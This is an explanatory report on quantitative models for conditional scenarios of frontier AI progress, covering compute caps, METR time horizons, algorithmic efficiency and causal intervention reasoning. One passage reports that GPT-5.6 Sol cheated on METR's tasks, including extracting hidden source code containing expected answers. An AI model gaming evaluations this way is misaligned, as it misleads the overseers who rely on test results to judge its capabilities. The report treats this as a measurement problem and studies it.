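# Which quantitative models can answer "what if" questions about frontier AI progress

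## What is a conditional scenario, and which models can produce one?

A conditional scenario describes how AI would develop if a named condition held, such as a chip shortage or a strict new law, without claiming that the condition will hold. Most forecasts of progress in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) give a date instead. In early 2026, for example, the forecasting website Metaculus put artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, at about 2033. That is an unconditional forecast, a statement of what will happen that already averages in the likelihood of every condition, including a shortage or a new law.

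Averaging over scenarios hides how much a policy would change the outcome, which is what a policymaker most needs to know. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a forecaster sees a 25% chance that governments cap the computing power of AI companies. She thinks AI has a 20% chance of reaching some milestone by 2030 under a cap and a 60% chance without one. Her unconditional forecast is then 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60%, or 50%. A colleague who thinks the chance is 50% with or without a cap publishes the same forecast. A minister deciding whether to propose the cap needs the separate forecasts of 20% and 60%, and cannot work them out from the 50% alone.

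In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts partly because hearing that an event has a 20% chance tells them little about whether any course of action would change that chance. They recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. Language models drafted most of the review's text and the RAND team checked it, so its account of how officials behave deserves some care, but the point about probabilities doesn't depend on that account. Likelihoods still matter for conditions that nobody controls. For example, a government that cannot prevent an investment slump has to judge how likely one is before it spends money preparing.

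A projection extends a measured trend at a stated rate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line to twelve frontier models, from 2012 to estimated training runs of 2026, and finds that the number of arithmetic operations in the largest runs grew about 3.5-fold a year. If that rate continued to 2035, the number would be about 80,000 times the 2026 figure. In another of the paper's scenarios, with growth of 4.2-fold a year, it would be about 400,000 times the 2026 figure. The paper fairly calls these "conditional extrapolations rather than predictions", but the only condition is that growth keeps to the chosen rate, and nothing in the calculation would make that rate change.

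### What the models measure

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run experiments and serve users. These uses compete for the same chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economist's model of rival AI companies, in which each company divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research.

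Many scenarios depend on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure it by the training compute needed to match the text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, an early language model. Better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a different method in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and estimate about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly twofold to 37-fold.

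Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer can double it by buying twice the training compute or by finding methods that need half as much compute for the same performance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year from the combined effect of better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms.

Two measures of capability recur. The time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. According to Sarma and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of acceleration in the later data. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single score for each AI model, which the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.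 Cunningham and colleagues regard both measures as flawed but use the index for lack of a better measure. A time horizon grows by doublings, whereas the index rises by points, so a percentage effect on one does not translate directly into a percentage effect on the other.

### Observing a condition and imposing one

Compute growth could halve because investors lose faith in AI and spend less on every part of it, or because a government bans large chip purchases while investment continues. A model that gives the same answer in both cases is wrong about at least one of them, unless the other differences between them don't affect the outcome.

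Judea Pearl worked out the standard way to distinguish observing a variable's value from imposing it. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 1995) represents a system as a set of equations, one per variable, in which each variable depends on its causes and on a disturbance that stands for unmeasured influences. An analyst who observes a variable's value keeps every equation and uses the value to draw inferences about the rest of the system, including the variable's causes. To impose a value, the analyst replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and solves the remaining equations. An intervention is a condition imposed in this way, from outside the system.

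Their worked example is a coffee market. Households want 1.8 fewer units for every extra dollar on the price, and the price rises by 50 cents for every extra unit they want. On average, coffee costs $5 and demand is 10 units. If a government sets the price at $7, the price equation no longer applies and the demand equation gives 19 − 1.8 × 7 = 6.4 units. If an analyst merely observes coffee selling at $7 in a free market, expected demand is 9.66 units, because a high price there partly reflects unusually strong demand, which nearly cancels the effect of the price itself. An official who used past sales to estimate the effect of a $7 price control would therefore expect demand to fall by a third of a unit, when it would actually fall by 3.6 units.

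The calculation should still use evidence about the present. Balke and Pearl add tea, which people buy more of when coffee is expensive, and suppose that tea sales are currently low. Low tea sales suggest that coffee is cheap, which suggests that underlying demand for it is weak, so expected demand for coffee under a $7 price control drops from 6.4 units to 5.13. The analyst first infers the hidden state of the system from everything observed, then replaces the equation, then solves. A scenario for frontier AI needs the same steps in the same order, because any cap on compute would apply to companies as they are now, with their current staff and chips.

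Economists often instead fit the outcome to the policy variable in past data and use the fitted line to predict the effect of a new policy. This is safe only if past decisions did not respond to anything else in the system. Tax rates, the paper's example, don't meet this condition because governments have always changed them in response to economic conditions. Compute doesn't meet it either. Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that one investment process drives both compute and the hiring of researchers, in which case years of fast compute growth were also years of fast hiring.

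An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose capability growth equals 0.6 times compute growth plus 0.4 times growth in the number of researchers, and the two inputs have always grown at the same rate as each other. An analyst with data on compute alone would find that capability grew exactly as fast as compute every year, giving a perfect fit and a coefficient of 1.0.

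Suppose compute and staff have both been growing at 40% a year, so capability has too. If a slump halves both growth rates, progress falls to 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 20% = 20% a year, exactly as the compute-only fit predicts. If a law instead halves only compute growth, progress falls to 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28%, but the fit still predicts 20%.

More years of the same data would not show which weights are right, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would have produced the same history as weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The law cuts progress by 45% with the first pair and by 10% with the second. Choosing between them requires a case in which compute and researchers grew at different rates, an experiment, or an argument from theory. The 30% figure also depends on the assumption that the law leaves hiring alone. If companies spent the money they saved on chips to hire people, and researcher growth rose to 60%,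 the rate of progress would be 36%, only a tenth lower than without the law.

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with other inputs fixed. Gan assumes an elasticity of 0.5 between research compute and the pace of progress at a given capability, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. The 1.0 from the compute-only fit is not an elasticity, because the number of researchers also changed as compute changed. Anyone who uses the 0.6 to predict the effect of a new law also treats it as a structural parameter, meaning a number that should stay the same when policy or incentives change. But it may change if developers reorganise their research in response to a new policy regime (the set of rules, enforcement and expectations under which they make decisions). Economists call this worry the Lucas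 critique. Balke and Pearl distinguish it from their own point, which holds even for physical systems, where no one adapts.

OpenAI provides a real example. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute for experiments is the only input to better algorithms, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. An appendix adds researchers as a second input. Using outside estimates of the weights on each input, and with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth alone would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%. If staff growth also halved, the slowdown would be the full 50%. The two results are much closer than in the invented case because compute accounts for about nine-tenths of the time horizon's growth under these estimates. Whitfill and colleagues describe the 45% figure as a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it relies on an equation that assumes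 how easily researchers can substitute for compute.

That last assumption is hard to settle from data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of a more flexible equation. In the baseline version, they found that compute and research labour were substitutes, so a company short of chips could make up much of the loss by hiring. The second version accounts for the growing size of the models researchers need to experiment on. In that version the two were complements, so extra researchers without chips would achieve little. The same data therefore support opposite answers about the effect of a cap on compute, depending on which version the modeller uses, and the modeller has to make that choice on grounds other than the data.

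### From fitted trends to developers' choices

The models that can produce conditional scenarios range from mostly data-driven to mostly theory-driven. Sarma and colleagues sort forecasting methods by the source of their numbers (surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models, trends). For conditional questions, it is more useful to sort models by their exogenous inputs, which are the quantities a model takes as given. A user can change an exogenous input and rerun the model. A model cannot represent a condition that corresponds to none of its inputs or equations.

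| Class of model | Exogenous inputs | What it explains | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trends, as in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | The date and the assumed growth rate | The level of one measure at each date, without its causes | How large would the biggest training runs be in 2035 if growth since 2012 continued? |
| Input-based models, as in Whitfill and colleagues | The future path of compute, sometimes also the number of researchers | Algorithmic progress and capability | How much later would AI complete month-long tasks if compute growth slowed? |
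| Research-feedback models, as in Cunningham and colleagues | Human research labour and, in the basic version, training compute | Algorithmic progress and capability, including the help that AI gives to AI research | Would progress keep accelerating if compute and human labour stopped growing? |
| Models of developers' choices, as in Gan | Compute growth, the number of companies, the commercial prize and the danger | The share of compute that each company puts into research, and so the pace | How much longer would development take if one rule on research shares bound every company? |

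The effect of the law that halves compute growth can be modeled to different degrees, depending on the type of model. A capability trend fitted to dates doesn't include compute, so a user can't apply the law to it. In a compute trend, like the one in the table, a user can halve the growth rate, but this gives a lower figure for compute and no answer about capability. An input-based model gives a direct answer, 50% or 45% in the OpenAI case. A model with research feedback adds a further slowdown, because slower progress leaves developers with weaker AI systems to help with the next stage of research. A model of choices can also include responses that counter the slowdown. For example, a company with fewer chips than it planned may move some of them from customers to research.

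The order is only approximate. Gan's model lets companies choose how to divide their compute but assumes that the total doubles every six months whatever they do, so it can't answer whether a law would deter investment in data centres. Some of the richer versions in Cunningham and colleagues let economic output pay for more compute, but no company in them makes strategic choices.

Models towards the bottom of the table depend more on calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that it reproduces chosen facts or assumed targets. Gan studies the takeoff period, which runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates the coding work of AI research, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He takes four of his targets from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three companies compete, and at full speed the period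 lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. That probability falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan also assumes that companies racing at full speed put half their compute into research, and he sets the strength of their rivalry so that three companies would choose to do so. The 18 months and the 50% share are therefore assumptions, not findings of the model. The model adds a comparison with other rules, given those targets, and Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same equations for capability and compute to study how governments could verify agreements on restraint, so a mistake in those equations would affect both papers.

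Structured judgement, in which experts answer precisely worded questions under a fixed procedure, falls outside the four classes of model. It can produce conditional scenarios by itself, and published sets of them exist. It can also supply inputs to any of the four classes, as less formal judgement already does. For example, the targets that Gan borrowed are judgements, and the future compute path in Whitfill and colleagues comes from OpenAI's own forecast of its spending up to 2030. Experts who supply such numbers need to know which kind of condition is meant. Asked what would happen "if compute growth halved", one expert may picture a slump that halves it and another a law that does. In the invented case above, they would answer 50% and 30% respectively, even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

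## What can trend extrapolation say about a changed world?

METR's time-horizon chart shows the best-known trend in AI forecasting. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development. But extrapolating the trend can't show what a slowdown would do, because the only input is the date.

### How METR builds the time horizon

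Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person from about a second to about 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable time.

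AI models then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability of success:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%, so the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task exactly as long as its horizon. If β were 1 (with natural logarithms), the model would succeed at 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks four times as long. The measured curves are about that steep or a little flatter, since the horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

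The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The line fitted to twelve frontier models shows the horizon doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizons are estimated without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

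Many objections to the measure concern its level. For example, the hired professionals didn't know the code they were working on, and on a handful of METR's own repair jobs such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. For a projection, though, an error in the level matters far less than an error in the slope. Kwa and colleagues work through a case that starts from a horizon of 39 minutes, doubles every 218 days, and reaches month-long tasks (167 working hours) in about 4.8 years. A true horizon half as long would delay that date by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

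The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use human completion times. Like the time horizon, it is based on item-response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams that estimates the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of results. Epoch AI treats AI models as the candidates and benchmarks as the questions. A point on the index has no meaning outside it. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Using data to the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from only about 8 points a year before. Using later data, it estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024.

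### The fitting window is the scenario

A trend line can only show what happens if its slope continues, and the slope depends on which years are included in the fit. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, and reported a doubling time for each of three starting years. The table starts from the horizon of about 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and extrapolates to the end of 2027 at each doubling time.

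| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2027 (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks |
| From 2023 | 131 days | about 470 hours, or nearly three working months |
| From 2024 | 89 days | about 2,700 hours, or sixteen working months |

The largest of these three figures is 19 times the smallest, although all three come from the same series and the same kind of line. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. The doubling times also predate a March 2026 correction that lowered some recent horizons by up to a fifth.

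Published error bands usually don't account for the choice of which years to fit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits one line from 2019 and another from 2023, resamples the models 10,000 times and reports a band of crossing dates for each. Each band shows how far the line would move with a different selection of models from the same window, but doesn't cover the possibility that the other window is the right one. Kwa and colleagues' forecast also depended on the window. Their main fit had AI reaching month-long tasks in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, but using only data from 2024 and 2025 put about half the probability in 2027 or earlier. They had little confidence in the second result because it relied on seven models.

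Choosing between windows requires a view about what caused the growth. Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, may explain the faster growth since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand faster than everything else. Kwa and colleagues thought a one-time boost was possible but further acceleration more likely. Choosing the 89-day line therefore means assuming that developers will keep finding gains of this kind, and choosing the 196-day line that those gains will run out. Both are conditional scenarios, and it would help if they were published as such.

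Claims that progress has sped up also depend on the baseline period. METR spent August to October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.

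The result also depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate on a benchmark index rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 when the newest internal models were added. He says that from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

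### The ceiling on measurement

Even the condition "this slope continues" is hard to check once models can complete nearly all the tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the series on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

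METR's (2026) June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can affect a horizon estimate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and leaves no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

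The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or 20 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time. If a cap on compute had taken effect in the spring of 2026, an official checking whether it was working could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same set of test runs. The lower figure would have suggested that progress had stalled since Claude Opus 4.6, and the higher one that horizons had grown more than twentyfold in under five months.

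In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

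Adding longer tasks makes it possible to measure longer horizons, but the relationship between human time and difficulty may be different for those tasks. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The assumption held up well overall, but tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no a priori reason to expect new tasks of several days or weeks to follow the old relationship. If difficulty rose unusually steeply somewhere in that range, horizons would grow more slowly there, and the slowdown would look the same on the chart as the effect of a policy.

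### What the record supports

Trends still have advantages over more elaborate models. An exponential has only two parameters, but it explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizons in METR's original series. It also makes predictions that anyone can check. Kwa and colleagues checked their trend against older models. Their early data covered nine models from 2023 and 2024, and dropping the 2023 models changed the doubling time from about six months to about three. They judged this too unstable to extrapolate, so they wrote 66 very short tasks that could measure models back to GPT-2. The doubling time was 172 days using only data from 2023 to 2025 and 207 days using the full six years, a difference within the margin of error.

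The long-run trend did less well in a forward check. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calculated that this trend implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. It guessed 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. From there, even the slow 196-day doubling time would give about 38 hours by December. The post doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because it rests on few long tasks, but the forecast erred on the low side, as trends fitted to the shorter windows would have implied.

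The choice of window matters much less over short periods. Ninety days after a horizon of 12 hours, the 89-day doubling time gives 24 hours and the 196-day doubling time gives 16 or 17, a gap smaller than the error on most individual measurements. Another reason to trust a trend for a few months is that the chips and data centres behind the next models mostly exist already. A law that restricts new data centres might therefore leave the trend intact for a while, but an immediate ban on large training runs would not.

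All of this evidence comes from test scores. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work. It finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If real tasks were harder than test tasks only by a constant factor, the slope would be the same, and earlier evidence suggested this. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates had risen about as fast on their messier tasks, such as those with unclear feedback or changing conditions, as on their tidier ones. But none of their tasks scored above 8 on a 16-point messiness scale, and they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Naam's comparison covers only four months at one company, which is too little to establish a different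 slope, but it is enough reason to doubt that a benchmark trend can predict how soon AI will take over research work.

### Calendar time is not a cause

The essay *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* points out that the date axis of METR's chart combines compute, staff, data and investment, all of which have grown rapidly. Horizons grow because of inputs like these rather than the passage of time itself. A trend in calendar time has no equation for any of them, so an analyst cannot set one to a new value the way the coffee example set the price.

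The slope is the combined effect of all these inputs. As in the invented case of compute and researchers, we can't tell from the slope alone how much a cap on compute would reduce it. The slope can also change while compute growth stays the same. METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and very tentatively attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

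A user can enter a different slope. If the 89-day doubling time became 178 days in February 2026, the horizon at the end of 2027 would be about 180 hours instead of 2,700. But the user has to assume the new doubling time, so the extrapolation can't be used to find out which law, if any, would cause it. This is why Whitfill and colleagues make the horizon depend on compute instead of the date.

The same objection applies to the scenario in which nothing changes. The essay cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute doubles every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs at the end of 2027 would need about 14 times as much compute as those of February 2026. Anyone who extends METR's line to that date assumes that companies will find the money, chips and electricity for this, or that better algorithms will make up the difference. That may well happen, but it is a strong assumption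 for a scenario that people often treat as neutral. It also affects policy estimates, because the estimated effect of a cap is the difference between the paths with and without it. If compute growth was going to slow anyway, comparing the capped path with a straight line overstates the cap's effect.

### Break points and other curves

One remedy is to let the slope change partway through the series. Kwa and colleagues recommended a formal test for such a break if the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. The test can show whether a change of slope is larger than chance would produce, and the analyst no longer has to pick the starting year by eye. This improves the description of past growth, but it can't predict when future breaks will come, because no past data point bears on their timing.

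If the horizon keeps doubling every 89 days until the end of 2026 and then slows to doubling every 196 days, as the argument about reinforcement learning might suggest, it grows from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 570 hours by the end of 2027. If the slowdown comes six months later, it reaches about 1,200 hours by the same date. Delaying the slowdown by half a year therefore roughly doubles the result, and to date the slowdown, the analyst has to judge when reinforcement learning will stop outgrowing the rest of the compute budget. Since that is a judgement about inputs, it would be better to include those inputs in the model.

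There is too little data to fit other curves reliably. A logistic curve rises exponentially and then levels off, which suits forecasters who expect limits, but its early part is almost identical to an exponential. Two invented logistic curves can illustrate this. Both start at 12 hours and at first double about every 131 days, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 hours and the other a ceiling of 10,000. After 131 days they stand at 23.7 and 24.0 hours, a difference far too small for METR's tests to detect. By the end of 2027 they stand at about 320 and 450 hours, and the gap keeps widening after that. METR says it did not fit a logistic curve because tiny changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings.

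An AI that could complete any task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If developers ever build one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues still chose not to fit a faster-than-exponential curve to twelve models, because the extra parameters would probably fit noise. Even a well-fitted curve would be of little use for a changed world. People usually expect faster-than-exponential growth because they think AI will speed up AI research. A cap on compute might weaken that effect, since automated researchers also need chips to run on and to experiment with, but a curve in calendar time would give the same forecast with or without the cap.

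## What happens to AI capability if compute growth slows?

When a model ties the time horizon to compute instead of the date, a user can enter a slower path for a developer's research compute and see how much later each capability would arrive. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, with both measured in doublings per year. If a company's compute had been quadrupling every year (two doublings) and then only doubled each year, its time horizon would grow at half its old rate.

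### From compute to the time horizon

The model has two equations. The first makes the horizon h depend only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute C:

h = F(A × C)

A 1% rise in effective compute raises the horizon by ε%, whether it comes from more chips or better algorithms. The horizon therefore grows at ε times the sum of the growth rates of C and A.

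The second equation explains where better algorithms come from. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, so progress depends on experimental compute, E:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^θ

Here k is a constant, λ sets how much more experiments help, and θ sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. If E stopped growing, the rising A in the denominator would gradually slow progress toward zero. Progress holds steady only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/θ times as fast as E.

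The last step assumes that developers always split research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, so both grow at the same rate g. Then:

growth rate of h = ε × (1 + λ/θ) × g

The 1 in the brackets is the contribution of larger training runs, and λ/θ is the contribution of better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ/θ from an analysis of OpenAI that Whitfill wrote with Anson Ho of Epoch AI. With these numbers, the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute, and the two contributions are almost equal.

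Their forecasts don't need either number. They are calculated by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth, using OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, and multiplying the result by whatever compute growth the user expects. The two grew at nearly the same rate over that period. The compute record comes from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates of spending, and converting dollars into computation took some guesswork about chips and prices. A bigger problem is that the growth rates of any two steadily growing quantities have a constant ratio, whether or not one quantity causes the other to grow. The causal claim comes from the two equations and depends on how reliable they are.

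The formula also works better for a slowdown than for a freeze, because it gives the growth rate that algorithms settle into after a change and leaves out the transition. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the transition takes only months while compute is growing fast. If compute stopped growing, the formula would put algorithmic progress at zero, but under the second equation it would fade slowly. With θ equal to 1 and compute that had been quadrupling every year, algorithms would be improving at about 43% of their old rate one year into the freeze and 28% after two years.

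### A test on two families of models

If the first equation is right and ε is constant, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. This can be tested on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family contains models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Whitfill and colleagues ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, with less care than METR usually takes, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

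They then fitted a single slope to 30 data points, allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained about 91% of the variation left after those starting levels (R-squared = 0.906), over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute. But the horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size fell as the models got larger. That ratio probably stayed closer to constant across the models in METR's trend. The R-squared rose to 0.949 when the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same accuracy at predicting text.

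The paper describes the evidence as consistent with its theory but not decisive, which seems right for a test of two families. The test also covers only the first equation. It holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether fewer experiments would slow the discovery of better ones. That effect accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown.

### What a slowdown costs in time

Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or about 27 months at one doubling every seven months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the total rises to 53 months, so the slowdown adds about 27 months. At one doubling every four months, the same slowdown adds about 15 months. If horizon growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate, the extra time is the original time multiplied by (1/f − 1).

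| Horizon growth falls to | Extra months, if the horizon had doubled every 7 months | Extra months, if it had doubled every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of its old rate | 9 | 5 |
| 50% | 27 | 15 |
| 25% | 80 | 46 |

The delay grows faster than the slowdown, and it is longer for more demanding milestones because more doublings remain. For example, horizons at 80% success are about a fifth as long as at 50%, so a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only about 2.4 hours at 80%. That horizon would have to double 6.1 times to reach a month. If horizons would otherwise double every seven months, halving compute growth would add 43 months.

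Whitfill and colleagues find the same pattern in a scenario based on OpenAI's spending forecast, reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assume that growth after 2030 stays at its 2029–2030 rate and that chips keep getting cheaper at their 2018–2025 pace. Under these assumptions, AI completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Reaching 80% reliability on these tasks takes seven years longer than the trend implies, because more of the remaining doublings in task length occur after compute growth slows.

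These dates are sensitive to the shape of the curve. The researchers also tried a version in which ε falls as compute grows, to allow for the levelling off among the largest models. The R-squared improved only from 0.949 to 0.972, but the delay to week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. They treat their main projections as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute are diminishing. The data include too few large models to tell yet whether returns are diminishing.

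### Researchers, and the faster trend since 2024

The main model leaves out research staff entirely. An appendix adds them, with weight α on staff and 1 − α on experimental compute:

growth rate of h = ε × [(1 + (1 − α) × λ/θ) × g + α × (λ/θ) × growth rate of staff]

Ho and Whitfill put α at 0.67 for OpenAI, so staff count for twice as much as experiments in producing better algorithms. Staff still make little difference to the forecast, since larger training runs help regardless of headcount, and OpenAI's headcount has grown much more slowly than its compute. Halving only compute growth therefore slows the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%, which reduces the delay in the example above from 27 months to 22. Staff matter more if compute stops growing. The main formula then predicts no progress in the long run, whereas the appendix version predicts that hiring alone would double the horizon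 about every five years.

Neither version allows for AI systems that do research and so speed up improvements to their own algorithms. The researchers say their model holds only until this process begins. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its author calls rough, argues that there is a good chance a shortage of compute would not prevent such an explosion.

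The third assumption, that horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, looks weaker than it did in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that horizons have grown faster since 2024 without a matching acceleration in compute, and concludes that capability may depend less on compute than people had thought.

How much this matters depends on where the additional growth came from. Suppose the horizon now doubles every four months. If all of that growth still depends on compute, halving compute growth delays month-long tasks by 15 months, as in the table. If only the old seven-month pace depends on compute, the horizon would double every 5.6 months after the slowdown, and the delay would be about six months.

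The second possibility probably can't last if reinforcement learning is behind the acceleration, because that training also uses compute and can grow faster than the rest of the compute budget only for a while. A cap would slow progress less than Whitfill and colleagues predict if it were imposed during that expansion, but might slow it about as much as they predict if it were imposed afterwards.

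The speed-up that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dated to April 2024 seems unlikely to be a false alarm, because METR's horizons, which are measured on different tasks, sped up at around the same time. Their dating method alone would leave more doubt. When they tested it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

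### Do better algorithms depend on scale?

A cap on compute would slow progress less if algorithms kept improving at their old rate. Estimates of that rate vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the usual starting point, estimates about 2.8-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in total. Whitfill and colleagues get their 3.5-fold estimate by first dividing horizon growth by ε to find how fast effective compute must have grown. They then subtract the growth in training compute and attribute the rest to algorithms.

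Ho and colleagues take a similar approach with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They measure how much capability rises with training compute within three families of Llama models, and credit algorithms with the progress that compute doesn't explain. Their central estimate is about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold, mostly because the results differ between families. Llama 2 implies fourfold and Llama 3.1 about twentyfold, because capability rose less with compute in Llama 3.1 and so more of the progress is credited to algorithms. The estimate by Whitfill and colleagues also relies on Llama 3.1, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

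The central estimate is that capability would still rise at a little over half its recent rate if training compute stopped growing. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving, and that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues say they don't have enough data to test the second assumption.

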